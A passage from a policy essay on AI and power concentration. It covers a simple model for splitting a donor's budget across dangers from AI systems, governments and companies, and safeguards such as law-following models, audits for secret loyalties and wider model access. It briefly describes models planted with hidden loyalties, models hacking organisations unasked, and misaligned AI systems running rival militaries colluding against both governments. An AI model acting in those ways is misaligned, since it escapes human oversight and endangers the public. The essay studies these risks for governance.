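The officials in charge have other interests in AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the task force behind the deadlines. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. In October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The task force can put heavy pressure on companies, but the accord gives nobody a comparable role inspecting the government.

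The government was already a large customer. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Pentagon agreed in May with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks. The four layers might make those models less likely to hack something by accident, but they would not stop an official from using a model that works as intended to investigate people he disliked.

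The Privacy Act bound federal agencies but not companies, and the new American rules mostly do the reverse. The two gaps also combine, because neither California's law nor the accord would restrict an agency that used AI to analyse location records bought from a broker.

### How to divide a budget when the ranking might be wrong

A donor can use a simple model to work out how much to hedge. Suppose the donor cares about *n* possible sources of danger, and gives each a weight *p* for how likely it is to cause a catastrophe and a share *x* of the budget. The weights add up to 1, and so do the shares. If every doubling of the money spent on one danger does the same amount of good, the total benefit is the sum of *p* log *x* over all the dangers.

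At the best split, an extra dollar does equal good wherever it goes. Otherwise, the donor could do more good by moving money. The good an extra dollar does is proportional to *p/x*. The weights *p* and the shares *x* both add up to 1, so this ratio can be equal everywhere only if each *x* equals its *p*. A donor who gave AI systems a weight of 0.7, governments 0.2 and companies 0.1 should therefore divide the money in those proportions.

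Suppose there is a chance *e* that this ranking is uninformative, in which case all *n* dangers deserve equal weight. The best share for each danger then changes from *p* to (1 − *e*)*p* + *e/n*. With *e* at 0.3, AI systems get 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.1, or 0.59, while governments get 0.24 and companies 0.17.

These inputs are invented, and the five historical cases do not give an error rate that one could use for *e*. The answer also depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful:

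| Assumption | AI systems | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking is certain, and each doubling does equal good | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| There is a 30 percent chance that the ranking is useless | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| The same doubt, but benefit grows with the square root of spending | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| The same doubt, but every dollar does as much good as the last | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
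| The same doubt, equal good from each doubling, and work on companies is three times as tractable | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

With constant returns, the donor should put everything into the danger with the highest weight, because the hundredth grant is as useful as the first. Doubt about the ranking then doesn't change where the money goes, as long as AI systems still rank first. Tractability, meaning how much a given effort achieves, matters as much as the size of the danger. The last row triples the weight for companies and rescales the shares to add up to 1.

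In the model, small mistakes in dividing the budget also do little harm. If the second row is right, a donor who follows the first loses the equivalent of about 3 percent of the budget. Spending 98 percent on AI systems and 1 percent on each of the others would be like losing 61 percent. At that split, an extra dollar for work on governments would do about 40 times as much good as one for work on AI systems.

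Nobody knows whether real spending is that lopsided, because the data aren't broken down by actor. The logarithm also exaggerates the harm of neglect, because it makes spending nothing infinitely bad. Other people may already be spending money on the same problem, as civil liberties groups are on government surveillance.

Work on power concentration may be less tractable than research on AI systems. 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but warns that badly executed plans could backfire and advises most people to keep the danger in mind without working on it directly. Campaigners against a government may get only one chance, while technical researchers can test a method on a model and try again if it fails.

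### Guards that work whoever is in control

A donor who is unsure whom to fear can pay for an actor-neutral guard. Suppose a dollar spent on this guard does a fraction *r* as much good against each danger as a dollar spent on a guard designed for that danger. If the donor has already split the budget among *n* dangers in the best way, the neutral guard is worth adding when *n* × *r* exceeds 1. With three dangers, it needs to be just over a third as effective against each one as the guard designed for it.

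Cotra proposes that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company. She also proposes internal controls that would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model differently. A law-abiding AI system would refuse to help an executive carry out a coup or a president cancel an election. Davidson and colleagues similarly want developers to include rules against helping with coups in the instructions that shape their models, and want governments to require military AI to follow the law.

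Anthropic took a step in this direction in January 2026, when it published a constitution for Claude. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company said some specialised models did not fully fit it. An army would be more likely than most customers to want a specialised model.

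A model that obeyed the law would do least to restrain the people who make the law. It could still analyse purchased location data, for example. It would also have to interpret the law, which is hard even for judges, who disagreed over Anthropic's blacklisting. A military model would often be useless if it had to wait for the courts, but letting it act on its own interpretation would give it a power that nobody had voted to give it.

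This safeguard also depends on alignment. Developers who could reliably train a model to follow the law could also train it to obey a dictator, so someone has to check which they trained it to do.

Audits for secret loyalties are meant to provide that check. Inspectors would not have to guess whether an executive, an official or a foreign spy had planted the loyalty. But a deliberately hidden loyalty might be harder to find than the misalignment that METR doubted Anthropic could detect. An audit could still help by examining who had access to the training process and whether anyone had changed the records.

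Auditors also need to be independent. Cotra says a third party would have to verify both of her main proposals. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, which may hesitate to upset a client. A government auditor might be harder for companies to influence, but it would learn about their most capable models while working for the government, which could also misuse those models.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing advanced AI among several independent groups, so that no small group controls it alone. Within a government, that could mean giving Congress, the courts and inspectors general AI systems as good as the president's. A congressional committee could then use its own AI to search an agency's records for illegal orders. This would help less if one party controlled every branch and its members did not want to investigate. Each additional copy would also be another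 target for thieves.

Cotra also proposes requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally. That would end a company's exclusive access, since its rivals and the government could buy the same abilities. The rule would need to limit prices, since a company could otherwise comply by charging a trillion dollars. It would also need to define internal use, because a company might describe everything its best model did as testing.

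Selling models outside the company would restrain its leaders but could help malicious users. Some customers would ask models to break into real organisations, which models have already done without being asked. Selling only to vetted buyers would reduce this danger, but it would give a good deal of power to whoever did the vetting. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would spread access further, but users could then remove its safeguards with additional training. The Future of Life Institute has funded a search for safeguards that would survive such training.

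### When one guard strengthens another actor

The government's review of new models shows how a safeguard against one actor can help another. Under an executive order of June 2026, companies can let national security agencies examine their most capable hacking models during a 30-day window. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the agencies have no authority to block a release. The review could still give them time to prepare for new kinds of attack, but it would also give them knowledge of powerful tools before the public has them.

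The White House kept confidential the details of a process that gave the government priority access to frontier AI. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates objected to this secret process and asked Trump in September to publish the details. The White House could publish the rules without revealing how any model works, and Congress could then see which agencies got access and what they could do with it.

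Security inside companies involves a similar trade-off. Davidson and colleagues want strong protection against people who might steal a model or tamper with its training. But if secrecy means only a few employees can see the work, those employees can more easily make a model secretly loyal to themselves. The coup report therefore also recommends more openness about what models can do and how companies use them.

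Competition leaves less time for safety work, and it may not keep the AI systems themselves in check. Cotra describes how misaligned systems running the American and Chinese armed forces might cooperate against both governments, even if the systems had different aims. In that case, dividing AI systems among several owners would offer less protection than one might expect.
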